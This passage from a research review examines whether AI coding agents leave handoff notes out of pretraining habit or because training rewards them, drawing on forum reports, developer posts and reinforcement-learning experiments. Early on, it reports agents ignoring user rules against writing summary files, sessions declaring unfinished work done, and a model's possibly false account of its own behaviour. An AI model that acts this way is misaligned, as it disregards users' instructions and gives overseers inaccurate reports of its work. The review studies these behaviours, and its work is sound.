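Users of the Cursor editor have reported the same behavior in much smaller jobs. In a forum thread titled *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, one user lists five files that Sonnet 4.5 wrote after changing a notification system, including a summary, a set of flowcharts and a deployment guide. A reply on behalf of the Cursor team calls this a known issue with Claude models and recommends a rule against summary files. *Claude Haiku 4.5 auto create .md file for small enhance*, a bug report from October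 2025, describes several new files after a two-line change.

A two-line change leaves most of the context window free, so the model had no need to save its state. These files fit Cognition's explanation less well than the notes in Devin do. The model may have written them out of a habit of documenting finished work, or because graders preferred well-documented answers. Judging by their names, most are meant for a person who wants to understand or deploy the change, and few look like records of unfinished work.

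Rules against the files have had mixed results. In *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, a user says that two short prohibitions stopped them. *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files* describes an accumulation of hundreds, each at least several hundred lines long, and reports that the agent usually ignored rules forbidding them. A habit that persists despite direct instructions is strong, but it is hardly evidence of concern for the reader, who had asked the agent to stop.

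The same author reports that the model does not behave this way in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and suspects that the cause is Cursor's system prompt (the instructions the software gives the model before the user's request). The main evidence is the model's explanation of its behaviour, which may well be false. *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* (2025) describes writing such files as the default behaviour of agents including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so Cursor's prompt can't be the only cause.

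The agent also wrote far more documentation in one project than in any other, and the author couldn't work out why. Such a difference would be unsurprising if the habit came from pretraining, which ties note-writing to the surrounding files.

Pretraining is less able to explain differences between models. Another user in the thread about work summaries saw the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 but not in earlier Sonnet models, Opus 4.1 or Opus 4.5, and had no rule for or against it. All of these models learned from large amounts of human documentation, so the difference more likely comes from their post-training. But this is one person's impression, and forum complaints can't show how often models write notes, because they come mostly from people annoyed by the files and seldom mention jobs after which the model left none.

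### What long projects left behind by default

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes nearly the opposite problem. A harness is the software that runs a model's tools and manages its context. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in a loop across many context windows with only a broad request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway through a feature, leaving it half-built and undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting the basic application to work again. Compaction, which summarizes earlier context, didn't prevent this because the summaries did not always pass on clear instructions.

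Later in a project, a new session would sometimes look around, see that much of the work existed, and declare the job done.

Anthropic solved these problems with instructions and files. In the first session, it uses a special prompt to have the model create a script called init.sh, a log called claude-progress.txt, and a first commit to the project's version history. The model also expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 in the claude.ai example, and marks every one as failing so that the remaining work is clear in later sessions. In each later session, Anthropic prompts the model to make incremental progress, leave the code in a state that another developer could pick up, and write a structured update.

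The contrast with Sonnet 4.5's surplus of files may come partly from when each agent stopped. An agent that writes its summary after finishing a job leaves nothing if its context runs out first. Much human documentation, such as changelogs, describes finished work, so an agent that copied the habit from it could easily leave no note when a job is interrupted, which is when a successor most needs one.

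Anthropic says that its solution drew on what effective software engineers do every day. So the agent got this human practice from a prompt, after the model had failed to apply it unaided. This is modest evidence that pretraining doesn't give models a dependable habit of leaving notes. The evidence is only modest because Anthropic doesn't say in how many sessions the agent left notes by default, and because a request to build a whole website in one go gives an agent little reason to stop and write.

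In March 2026, Anthropic revisited this work in a second post. Sonnet 4.5 had tended to wrap up early so strongly that compaction alone was not enough, so the harness used context resets, each with a structured handoff. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and the developer dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the leftover resets "dead weight".

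Both models were in use by late November 2025, about two months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. So a behaviour at the end of the context window can be prominent in one model and nearly absent from another of about the same age. Human documentation can't have changed much in that time. However, the posts cover the rush to finish, not whether unprompted notes became rarer along with it.

### Notes in a larger sample of sessions

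The best counts come from Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*. They analysed 557 real coding sessions that developers had contributed to a public collection, in which agents searched for, read, created or edited documents 3,033 times. Working notes, such as plans, brainstorms and review logs that an agent writes for its own use, accounted for 25.1% of these interactions, compared with 1.3% for API references, which tell programmers how to call a piece of software. The agents wrote or edited working notes 367 times and consulted them 382 times.

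Gao and Chen classify 70.2% of all document interactions as self-initiated and 20.4% as responses to a user's instruction. These percentages combine reading with writing and cover every type of document, so they don't establish that agents write most of their notes unasked. The classification also looks back only four events. If a session began with the software loading a standing instruction to keep notes, a note written an hour later would probably count as self-initiated.

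*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a deployed agent's instruction file, which includes a warning that "mental notes" don't survive a restart and an instruction to document each mistake "so future-you doesn't repeat it". Anyone who saw only the resulting notes could wrongly conclude that the agent wrote them without being asked.

The counts also don't show whether an agent reopened its notes in the same session or a later one. Notes reopened during the same task are scratch notes, which an ordinary reward can reinforce. The data therefore show that note-taking is common in practice, but not how often agents write notes for later sessions.

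Gao and Chen also observe that no benchmark rewards documentation work. If developers' private training doesn't reward it either, the large amount of documentation that agents produce is some evidence that a habit from pretraining survives reinforcement learning. In a separate collection of 33,097 pull requests by agents, 41.5% changed some documentation. But users may have asked for many of those changes, and developers can reward things in training that public benchmarks leave out.

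### Summaries that earned reward in training

Some recent models have practised writing for a new context window during training, with a reward that covered what they did afterwards. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), OpenAI introduced one such model as its first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. In some internal tests, the model worked on a single task for more than 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't describe the reward, but training on tasks that span several windows would ordinarily favour summaries that help the model finish.

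In the March 2026 post *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how Cursor trained its Composer model. As in CompactionRL, the model continues from its own summary, and the final reward also covers that summary. Training therefore reinforces summaries that led to success and discourages those that lost something important.

After training, Composer needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. An untrained alternative needed a prompt of several thousand tokens and produced summaries of more than 5,000. Cassano and Rush report that the training halved the errors caused by compaction.

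One of Composer's summaries could pass for an excellent handoff note. Composer wrote it while adapting the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor, a job that took 170 turns. The summary records which system calls the simulator accepts, why ordinary compiler settings crash the program, and that the expected image file has never appeared. It also has a list near the end of things to do "for the next assistant", although Composer wrote the summary to continue its own work on the same task. The example comes from a test of an early checkpoint, but the reward in training covers summaries of this kind.

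A model trained this way might well write similar files at the end of a job, even when no reward covers the next session. Reinforcement learning would then explain much of its note-writing, and we could learn little from the notes' survival about whether a habit can last without reward. If this explains Sonnet 4.5's notes, they should cluster near the end of the context window, as they did in Devin. It would not explain the files that followed two-line changes.

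### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test whether the habit of writing notes is inherited from pretraining or learned in later training by giving the same tasks to a single model's base version, fine-tuned version and several reinforcement-learning checkpoints. The reinforcement learning would use isolated bug fixes that each fit in one context window, with no compaction and a grader that ignores notes.

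Half the task descriptions would mention that a new session will start on refunds tomorrow, and the other half that the company is scrapping the program tonight. None would ask for a note. The researcher would also train two copies of the fine-tuned model. One copy would have a separate token allowance for notes, while the other's notes would use up tokens that the repair might need. The researcher would test each copy with the same allowance it had in training.

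| Successor | Cost of a note | If the inherited habit survives | If training removes unrewarded habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Free | The note rate stays near the fine-tuned model's | The note rate falls, perhaps slowly |
| Expected | Uses task tokens | It falls somewhat, and least where the habit began strong | It falls quickly towards zero |
| None | Free | It stays near its own, probably lower, starting rate | It falls, as it does when a successor is expected |
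| None | Uses task tokens | Its odds fall by about the same factor as with a successor | It falls quickly towards zero |

The rows where notes don't reduce reward would best distinguish the two views. When notes do reduce reward, a decline is consistent with both views, because even the optimum under a KL penalty contains fewer notes. If notes also became rarer where they don't reduce reward, on average over several training runs with different random seeds, that would be evidence against the view that the habit survives.

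Including the fine-tuned model helps separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of reinforcement learning. Suppose the base model writes a free note 60% of the time, the fine-tuned model 35%, and the last checkpoint 34%. Comparing only the base model and the last checkpoint would suggest that reinforcement learning had removed almost half of the notes, when fine-tuning on examples had caused nearly all of the drop.

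Neither view predicts that training will raise the odds of a note when the model expects a successor relative to the odds when it expects none. If this did happen, and especially if the model gave up tokens it could have used on the task only when someone would read the note, the model would have learned something about the value of its notes to a reader. The researcher would then want to check whether a reward had accidentally covered later work. A third copy, trained with compaction but otherwise identical, would show how far the habit of writing rewarded summaries carries over to unrewarded notes.

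#### Running it on a base model

Until recently, the first step of this comparison was awkward because a base model has not learned to follow instructions or use tools in a fixed format. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) get round this by presenting the task as a log for the model to continue, with the opening steps copied from another model's attempt. The software runs each command the base model writes and adds the result to the log. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest of six base models fixed about 38% of the issues in a single attempt with one agent framework and 39% with another.

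Their method needs some changes before it can measure notes. The opening steps come from an instruction-tuned model, so the researcher would have to make sure they contain no progress file or plan to write one. Base models also solve fewer problems than trained ones, and an agent whose tests still fail has less to hand over. It would be fairer to start every model from the same log, at the point where the tests have just passed, and see what it writes next. Starting there also avoids most of the computation. Detecting a fall in the note rate from 60% to 50% takes about 390 attempts per model in each condition, or roughly 9,400 in total for a base model, a fine-tuned model and four checkpoints from each of the two runs.

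Notes are easy to undercount. When Gao and Chen sorted documents by file name and location, 54% of the interactions fell into a leftover category, and working notes emerged as a type only after a language model had classified those files. One family of agents wrote its files through shell commands, so the researchers found its documentation only by searching the text of the commands. If reinforcement learning changed how a model saves files, a count that missed the new method could wrongly suggest that the model had stopped writing notes.

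No published study appears to have run this comparison, or to have tracked unprompted handoff notes across reinforcement-learning checkpoints. In the closest work, Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through nine pretraining checkpoints and also compared base models with post-trained ones, but they analysed exploration, editing, testing, recovery and task completion.

Outside researchers could run part of this test now. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) lists base checkpoints alongside their post-trained releases, including pairs from the DeepSeek-V4, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 families. Comparing the models in each pair would show whether post-training as a whole had changed the note rate. It wouldn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, or distinguish notes that survived without reward from notes that compaction training had encouraged. A developer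 would have to test its own intermediate checkpoints to make those distinctions.

Even a pretrained model may be a misleading baseline, because developers now include records of agents at work in pretraining data. Qin and colleagues added such records in the third of their model's five pretraining stages. The model's success rate on software issues rose from 10% to 27% during that stage, though they also lengthened its context window. If the records contain agents' own progress files, a checkpoint from before the third stage would better show what the model had learned from human documentation alone.

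## Training experiments with and without credit for later episodes

Without a checkpoint study, the nearest evidence comes from experiments that train a model to write for its own later attempts and credit the writing with the reward from those attempts. Some also include a model trained in the ordinary way, with reward that ends with the episode. Comparing the two suggests what a model fails to learn from ordinary training, and perhaps what it loses.

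### Three attempts at one task

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task and stops once it succeeds. After a failure, the model is prompted to work out what went wrong and write an improved plan. The next attempt restarts the task with the earlier attempts and plans in the context window.

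Each attempt is an episode with its own score. For the action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ (counting from zero), the return is

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the maximum number of attempts. The cross-episode discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6, the same weight as in the earlier odds example with a later benefit. A success earns 10. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the actions in the first therefore get a return of 6 (ignoring any discount within an attempt), and if only the third succeeds they get 3.6. Ordinary training would give them zero in both cases. The training also credits each written plan with the reward that follows it.

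As a baseline, the researchers trained the same model on single attempts with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that LaMer also uses for its updates. This baseline learned from 24 separate attempts at each task and LaMer from eight series of three, so both had the same amount of data. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a series have to run one after another. Another baseline, Reflexion, prompts the model to reflect and try again without training it.

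The tasks in the table are Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and Webshop (finding a product that fits a description in a simulated online shop). The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of first-attempt failures that became successes by the third attempt.

| Task | Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
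| Sokoban | Reflexion | 6.4% | 9.8% | 12.1% | 6% |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 4% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 23% |
| MineSweeper | Reflexion | 5.5% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 5% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 6% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% | 54% |
| Webshop | Reflexion | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 7% |
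| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 66% |

#### Whether ordinary training eroded anything

On Sokoban, the GiGPO agent recovered a slightly smaller share of its failures than the untrained model did with Reflexion. According to an appendix, the GiGPO agent in these results retried without seeing its earlier attempts, so the gap is not evidence that training caused erosion. Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary training made the agent's attempts more alike, so it was less likely to try something new on a retry.

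When the GiGPO agent did see its earlier attempts and reflections, its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. Based on the first-attempt rates in the table, it went on to solve about 11%, 17.5% and 2% of the problems it had first failed, a larger share than Reflexion did on all three tasks. A model that plays better will also recover more often for reasons unrelated to notes, though its remaining failures are presumably harder.

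A better measure is how much the reflections add. They added almost nothing for the untrained model. Within three attempts, it solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles with reflections and 12.9% when it tried again without them. The figures were 9.8% and 8.6% on MineSweeper, and 3.5% and 2.3% on Webshop. After ordinary training, access to earlier attempts and reflections raised success by 3.8 percentage points on Sokoban and 5.3 on MineSweeper, and lowered it by 1.2 on Webshop.

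Ordinary training did little to build this skill, but there is no clear sign that it reduced it. The model had little of it to lose, since a model that can solve only one puzzle in fifteen probably can't explain its failures either. To detect a loss, researchers would have to start with a model whose notes already help.

#### What LaMer changed

LaMer's agent recovered from far more of its failures than the GiGPO agent did, even when the GiGPO agent had access to earlier attempts. LaMer's written reflections seem to have contributed. Jiang and colleagues trained versions that carried forward only the record of earlier attempts, only the reflections, or both. With only the record, the agents solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles, 69.5% of MineSweeper boards and 89.3% of Webshop tasks. With only the reflections, they solved 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%, slightly more than with both. Jiang and colleagues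 suspect that the reflections worked better alone because they are shorter and more focused.

Useful reflections may still contain poor reasoning. In one reflection the researchers published, a LaMer-trained agent recommends a MineSweeper cell because it touches no opened cell, then says the cell is next to one showing a 2. These claims contradict each other, because only opened cells show numbers. The reward depends on the next attempt's result, so a muddled plan gets credit if that attempt succeeds.

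LaMer succeeded less often than GiGPO on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop, where some information is hidden at the start, but not at Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. We would expect this pattern if the agent had learned to give up some immediate success for information. Doing so gives a higher score under the training objective. If a success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer scores 0.60 on MineSweeper and GiGPO scores 0.54.

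That would be the closest thing in these experiments to an agent giving something up to write a note, although it would be giving up game moves rather than tokens for the reflection. But LaMer also had less practice at first attempts, because they made up only part of its training data. And when Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LaMer did better on first attempts at MineSweeper, with 47.7% compared with 39.1%.

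### Short-sighted choices before this training

A model that neglects later benefits may have done so before any task-specific reinforcement learning. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a simple gambling problem in which a model has 50 turns to press buttons that pay different average amounts. Trying a new button may lower the payoff on that turn, but what the model learns can raise its payoffs for the rest of the run.

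With ten buttons, the smallest of three Gemma 2 models tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten turns and stayed with the best one they had found. When they had to choose without first writing out their reasoning, they tried only 25%. The largest model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases it still chose the best button it had already tried instead of the correct one.

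These models were greedy before the study trained them with reinforcement learning, so this training can't have caused the greed. Schmied and colleagues credited each choice with the rewards that followed it in the same run, and this made the models less greedy. They explored more, though still less than they should have. Rewards counted only within an episode can evidently teach a model to give up immediate reward for more reward later in that episode, just as they can teach a coding agent to keep scratch notes.

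The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action brought a low reward. This resembles adding an entry to a progress file because the file already has many. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that reinforcement learning weakened this tendency but did not remove it. The odds formula would predict this decline, since the habit lowered the reward.

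### Changing only the later credit

LaMer differs from ordinary training in that its agent practises writing and using reflections and also gets credit for later attempts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing only the credit. In its method, MR-Search, a model answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, then reflects and tries again. Unlike LaMer's agent, the model doesn't find out whether its previous answer was right.

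In the main version, the training signal for each attempt includes the results of all later attempts at full weight. In the comparison version, the discount factor is zero, so the signal includes only that attempt's own result, though the model still reflects and retries during training. On seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0% with credit for later attempts and 43.8% without it. Scores were higher with this credit on all seven sets, by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

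Search-R1, a method that trains on single attempts, averaged 43.5% in the same comparison and 42.1% in the paper's main results. More than half of MR-Search's advantage over it therefore appeared only when training gave credit for later episodes. The differences are small and reported without error bars, but they are all in the same direction.

However, the result is stronger evidence about the searches than about the reflections. The model writes each reflection and the next attempt in response to the same prompt, so the two seem to form one stretch of text. If so, a reflection is credited with the reward of the attempt it introduces even when the discount is zero. The comparison version mainly loses the incentive to search in ways that help later attempts.

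Xiao and colleagues also tried giving the first two attempts no direct reward, so that they could earn credit only through the later ones. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on a harder set of questions that requires longer searches, but fell on all seven other sets. Withholding direct reward from early attempts seems to help only when the task needs a lot of preparation.

Xiao and colleagues also gave Search-R1 extra rounds of reflection after training, and it improved only marginally. They attribute this to its training on single attempts. Their plot doesn't include an untrained model, so we again can't tell whether ordinary training weakened the ability to use reflections or never developed it.

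### Notes for a different task

A reflection in LaMer or MR-Search helps with another attempt at the same task, whereas the billing agent's progress file has to help with refunds, a different task in the same project. *Connect the Dots*, by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues who studied clipping), is closer to this situation. The agent works through a series of related tasks, and between tasks a separate prompt instructs it to update a short text of hints, which the software adds to its instructions for the next task. The series continues whether or not the agent succeeds.

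The training has to decide how much credit each update deserves. If $S$ is the number of tasks, numbered from zero, the return for the hints written just before task $j$ is

$$R_j^{\text{hints}}=\frac{1}{S-j+1}\left(r_j^{\text{format}}+\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1}r_\ell\right)$$

where $r_\ell$ is the reward for task $\ell$ and $r_j^{\text{format}}$ is a small reward for using the required format. The algorithm then subtracts the average return for hints at the same position in the other runs.

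If an agent writes hints after the first of four tasks, then succeeds, fails and succeeds on the rest, those hints have a return of 2/4, or 0.5, leaving aside the format reward. Successes before the agent wrote the hints don't count. If the average over all the runs is 0.3, the hints have an advantage of +0.2, and training makes such hints more likely. The researchers had also tried giving every part of a series the same total reward, but the model did not learn effectively that way.

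#### Results with Qwen3-8B

They tested the method on a version of FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Here the four controls are scrambled, so the agent doesn't know which one moves it up, down, left or right. The scrambling differs between environments but stays the same for the whole series. An agent that starts with holes on three sides has a 75% chance of losing on its first move, unless an earlier task has taught it the controls.

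Before training, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 18% of first tasks and 28% of fourth tasks. After training, it succeeded on 45% and 76%. Success on first tasks rose because the model got better at the game, but the lack of information at that stage limits this improvement. The difference between the first-task and fourth-task success rates, a rough measure of how much the agent gained from its notes, grew from 10 percentage points to 31.

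The 10-point gain before training suggests that the hints the model wrote on request already helped somewhat. At that point it had been through general post-training but not this method. But on a task that involved finding low-cost routes across a grid with hidden costs, the larger Qwen3.6-27B did worse on later tasks than on its first before training. From the second task on, its prompt contained both its own hints and a partly revealed map of the costs. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's limited ability on this task, and either addition could have confused it. After training, it did better on later tasks.

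The study compares the model before and after training with credit for later episodes. It doesn't include the model that would have been most useful for our question, one trained on the same games one task at a time. Without that model, we can't tell how much of the gain ordinary training would have produced, or whether ordinary training would have reduced the original 10 points.

Training on FrozenLake also improved results on simulated computer-terminal tasks that the model had not trained on. But the model did no better on later tasks in a series than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little to do with one another. Better hints therefore can't explain the improvement. When the model attempted the same terminal task repeatedly, later attempts did go better.

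#### Credit can also produce a habit

An appendix to *Connect the Dots* gives a reason to be cautious about what credit for later episodes teaches. In a simple mathematical model, an agent sees one of two situations and chooses between two actions. A different action is better in each situation, and the better one earns a reward of 0.6 while the other earns 0.4. If the two situations are equally common in training, the agent learns to choose according to the situation. If one situation comes up 80% of the time, the agent learns to prefer the action that is better there, and it keeps choosing that action in both situations throughout a simulation of 800,000 updates.

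In theory, the agent eventually learns the right rule if its parameters can grow without limit. With a penalty on large parameters, agents trained on splits of 70–30 or more uneven ended up strongly favouring one action in both situations.

If a developer trains the billing agent with credit for later sessions, and 80% of the training projects have a later session, the agent might learn to write a progress file every time, even for a program that the company is scrapping tonight. It would have learned to write notes because they improved its successor's results, but it would still be writing them out of habit. A developer who wanted the agent to consider whether it has a successor would need to include enough training projects with no later session.

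### Comparing runs that inherited different notes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method compares hints from runs that are not fully comparable, because the hints written earlier differ between runs. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this problem.

Suppose two copies of the billing agent each work through three sessions, writing notes on Monday and Tuesday and using them on Wednesday. The chance of success on Wednesday starts at 50%. A good Monday note adds 20 points, and a good Tuesday note adds 10. The first copy writes a good note on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday, so it has a 70% chance. The second writes a poor note on Monday and a good one on Tuesday, so it has a 60% chance. An algorithm that compares the two results will discourage the second copy's good Tuesday note because it happened to follow a poor Monday note.

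Yan and colleagues address this by saving the agent's memory before some sessions and repeating each of those sessions several times from the saved state. In the example, they would run Tuesday several times from the same poor Monday note. Repeats with a good Tuesday note would have a 60% chance of success and the others 50%, so training would reinforce the good note. The method, LoGo-GRPO, combines these local comparisons with comparisons of whole runs.

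The experiment compared LoGo-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on long conversations spread over as many as 32 sessions. A 7-billion-parameter model picked out facts and decided what to add, change or delete in a store of memories. A second model, kept fixed during training, then answered questions from that store. Answers were scored on how closely their words matched those of the correct answer, and the score was 49.7 out of 100 with LoGo-GRPO and 46.6 with ordinary GRPO. The share of necessary evidence missing from memory fell from 10.2% to 6.7%. Both versions received credit for later use of the memories, so the gain came from assigning that credit more accurately.

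Training with credit for later sessions can also fail over many sessions. When the researchers trained directly on 32 sessions, the score rose to 47 and then collapsed to 27, and the share of missing evidence reached 72%. Early mistakes in the memory carried over into every later session. Training on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32 avoided the collapse.

Yan and colleagues also had labels showing which session contained the evidence for each question's answer, so the algorithm could credit that session's memories. Developers of coding agents usually have no label linking a refund fix in a later session to the line of the progress file that made it possible.

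The reward included a penalty for letting the memory grow too large. Of the four penalty strengths tested, including zero, the second strongest gave the best scores. A length penalty makes notes less likely when the reward ignores later use. But in this experiment, the penalty discouraged redundant entries, while the reward for correct answers preserved the useful ones.

### What a request for notes leaves untested

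In all four experiments with notes, the researchers told the model to write them. Jiang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues prompted it to reflect after an attempt. Chen and colleagues had a separate step for updating hints, and the instructions for playing FrozenLake also said that what the agent learned might help with similar tasks later. Yan and colleagues told the model to extract facts. Because the prompts fixed when the model wrote, none of the experiments tested how often it would choose to write notes.

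These experiments show that credit for later episodes can make requested notes more useful, or at least make a model better at using them. That doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to write notes unasked. A model that always receives a request during training gets no practice in deciding whether a note is worth writing. Without the request, it might write no notes, or it might carry the habit over to ordinary work, as a coding model trained on compaction summaries might.

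LaMer's agent also reflects only after failing. The billing agent usually has to decide whether to write an explanation after its tests have passed, when nothing it has seen suggests that one is still needed.

Researchers could adapt LaMer to measure the note rate by making the reflection optional and taking its tokens from the allowance for playing the game. They could train one copy with a cross-episode discount of 0.6 and another with a discount of zero, and vary whether the agent expects another attempt, as in the test proposed for the billing agent. The copy with a discount of zero would show whether the model stops writing reflections unasked when they no longer earn reward, although Qwen3-4B may write too few at the start for a decline to be noticeable.

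## Whether the notes help the successor

Even if a model keeps writing handoff notes after reinforcement learning, the notes may be of little use. The billing agent's progress file could be of no help to the refunds session because the agent never understood the rounding bug, or because it understood the bug but left out the failed database change. The file could also be good, but the new session might misread or ignore it. These failures look alike in the successor's results, but a reward that ends with the episode would affect each one differently.

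### Taking over an interrupted repair

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) come closest to measuring how useful notes are on real code. They had Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, start work on 75 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They interrupted it after its first source code edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Many attempts never failed a test, so there were only 181 interruption points.

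At each point they froze the code, and a successor continued under four conditions. It received the code alone or the code with a full log of the earlier work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed headings. The successor was Qwen again or one of two other open models, Gemma and Devstral. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved, then the median number of events (the successor's actions and the tool outputs it received).

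| Successor | Code alone | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

A record of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59%. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. A summary's usefulness, by the earlier formula, was 9.4 percentage points for Devstral, 5.0 for Qwen and 1.7 for Gemma. Only Devstral's gains from notes were statistically clear.

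Most of Devstral's gain from summaries came from preserving fixes that were already correct. This was the case at 61 of the interruption points, where the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. Devstral kept it intact 47 times with the code alone and 60 times with a summary, which accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries. On the 110 unfinished repairs, summaries raised its successes only from 15 to 18, and Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without. Stating in a progress file that the job is done may therefore stop a successor from breaking a working fix.

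The notes could also save a lot of work. With a summary of at most 1,600 tokens, Qwen's median use of prompt tokens fell from 1.63 million to about 600,000. (Prompt tokens include the same context again at every step, so the totals grow quickly.) If the billing agent's reward includes a length penalty, the penalty applies to the tokens in the summary but doesn't account for the roughly one million prompt tokens the summary saves.

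After each interruption, KC and Budathoki had a model write these notes from the log, and software filled in parts of the structured version, such as the changed files and the latest test command. The results therefore don't measure how often an agent would write such a note unasked.

### When the writer has not worked it out

When notes from a real repair leave out a fact, we usually can't tell whether the writer didn't know it or knew it and didn't include it. Yibo Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* makes this easier to study with 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the researcher knows but the player doesn't. In one world, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps. It must discover that one button starts a timed operation, and that the other completes it only if the dials match the lamps and the player has made one further move.

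A designer can state each world's rules in 300 characters, as five to eight facts. The model used to check the worlds reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without a note and 95.8% with the designer's note, so failures on these worlds mostly come from not knowing the rules.

Liu calls one attempt a life and scores it from 0 to 5. One agent plays eight lives and remembers all of them. For comparison, eight agents play one life each in sequence, and each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. When writing the note, an agent sees only the note it inherited and its own life. The starting position changes each time, so the successor can use a general rule but not a memorised route.

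The scores below are averages over lives five to eight, except for agents without a note, whose scores are averages over single lives. The share lost is the difference between the full-memory and chain scores, divided by the difference between the full-memory and no-note scores. The last column gives the life at which the agent with full memory first matched the eighth agent in the chain.

| Model | No note | Chain of notes | Full memory | Share lost | Equivalent life |
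|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

All six models lost part of what they could have learned, and eight agents in a chain got about as far as one agent with full memory did in two and a half to four lives. But the notes still helped, since agents in the chain scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher than agents with no note.

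#### Where the loss arises

Liu ran two more chains to locate the loss. In one, each writer could read the record of every earlier life but still had only 300 characters for its note. In the other, the agents wrote no notes, and each new agent received the full record.

GPT-6.1 Sol illustrates the calculation. On the ten worlds where its loss was largest, it averaged 1.65 in the ordinary chain, 3.47 when writers could read the record, 4.29 when agents received the record itself, and 4.24 as a single agent with full memory. The total loss of 2.59 splits into three parts:

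$$\underbrace{4.24-1.65}_{2.59}=\underbrace{(4.24-4.29)}_{-0.05}+\underbrace{(4.29-3.47)}_{0.82}+\underbrace{(3.47-1.65)}_{1.82}$$

Replacing the agent has an effect of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fitting the record into 300 characters accounts for a loss of 0.82. The remaining loss of 1.82 comes from writing each note from the previous note and a single life.

Giving the writer the full record recovers 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which is worse at summarising a long record. Liu chose these worlds because the losses there were large, so the ordinary chains may have been partly unlucky and these percentages may be too high. Across all 56 worlds, the recovery for GPT-6.1 Sol was about 61%.

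Allowing 1,500 characters raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the same ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83. Changing the instructions had much less effect. The score was 1.98 when the model was asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it was asked for a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open.

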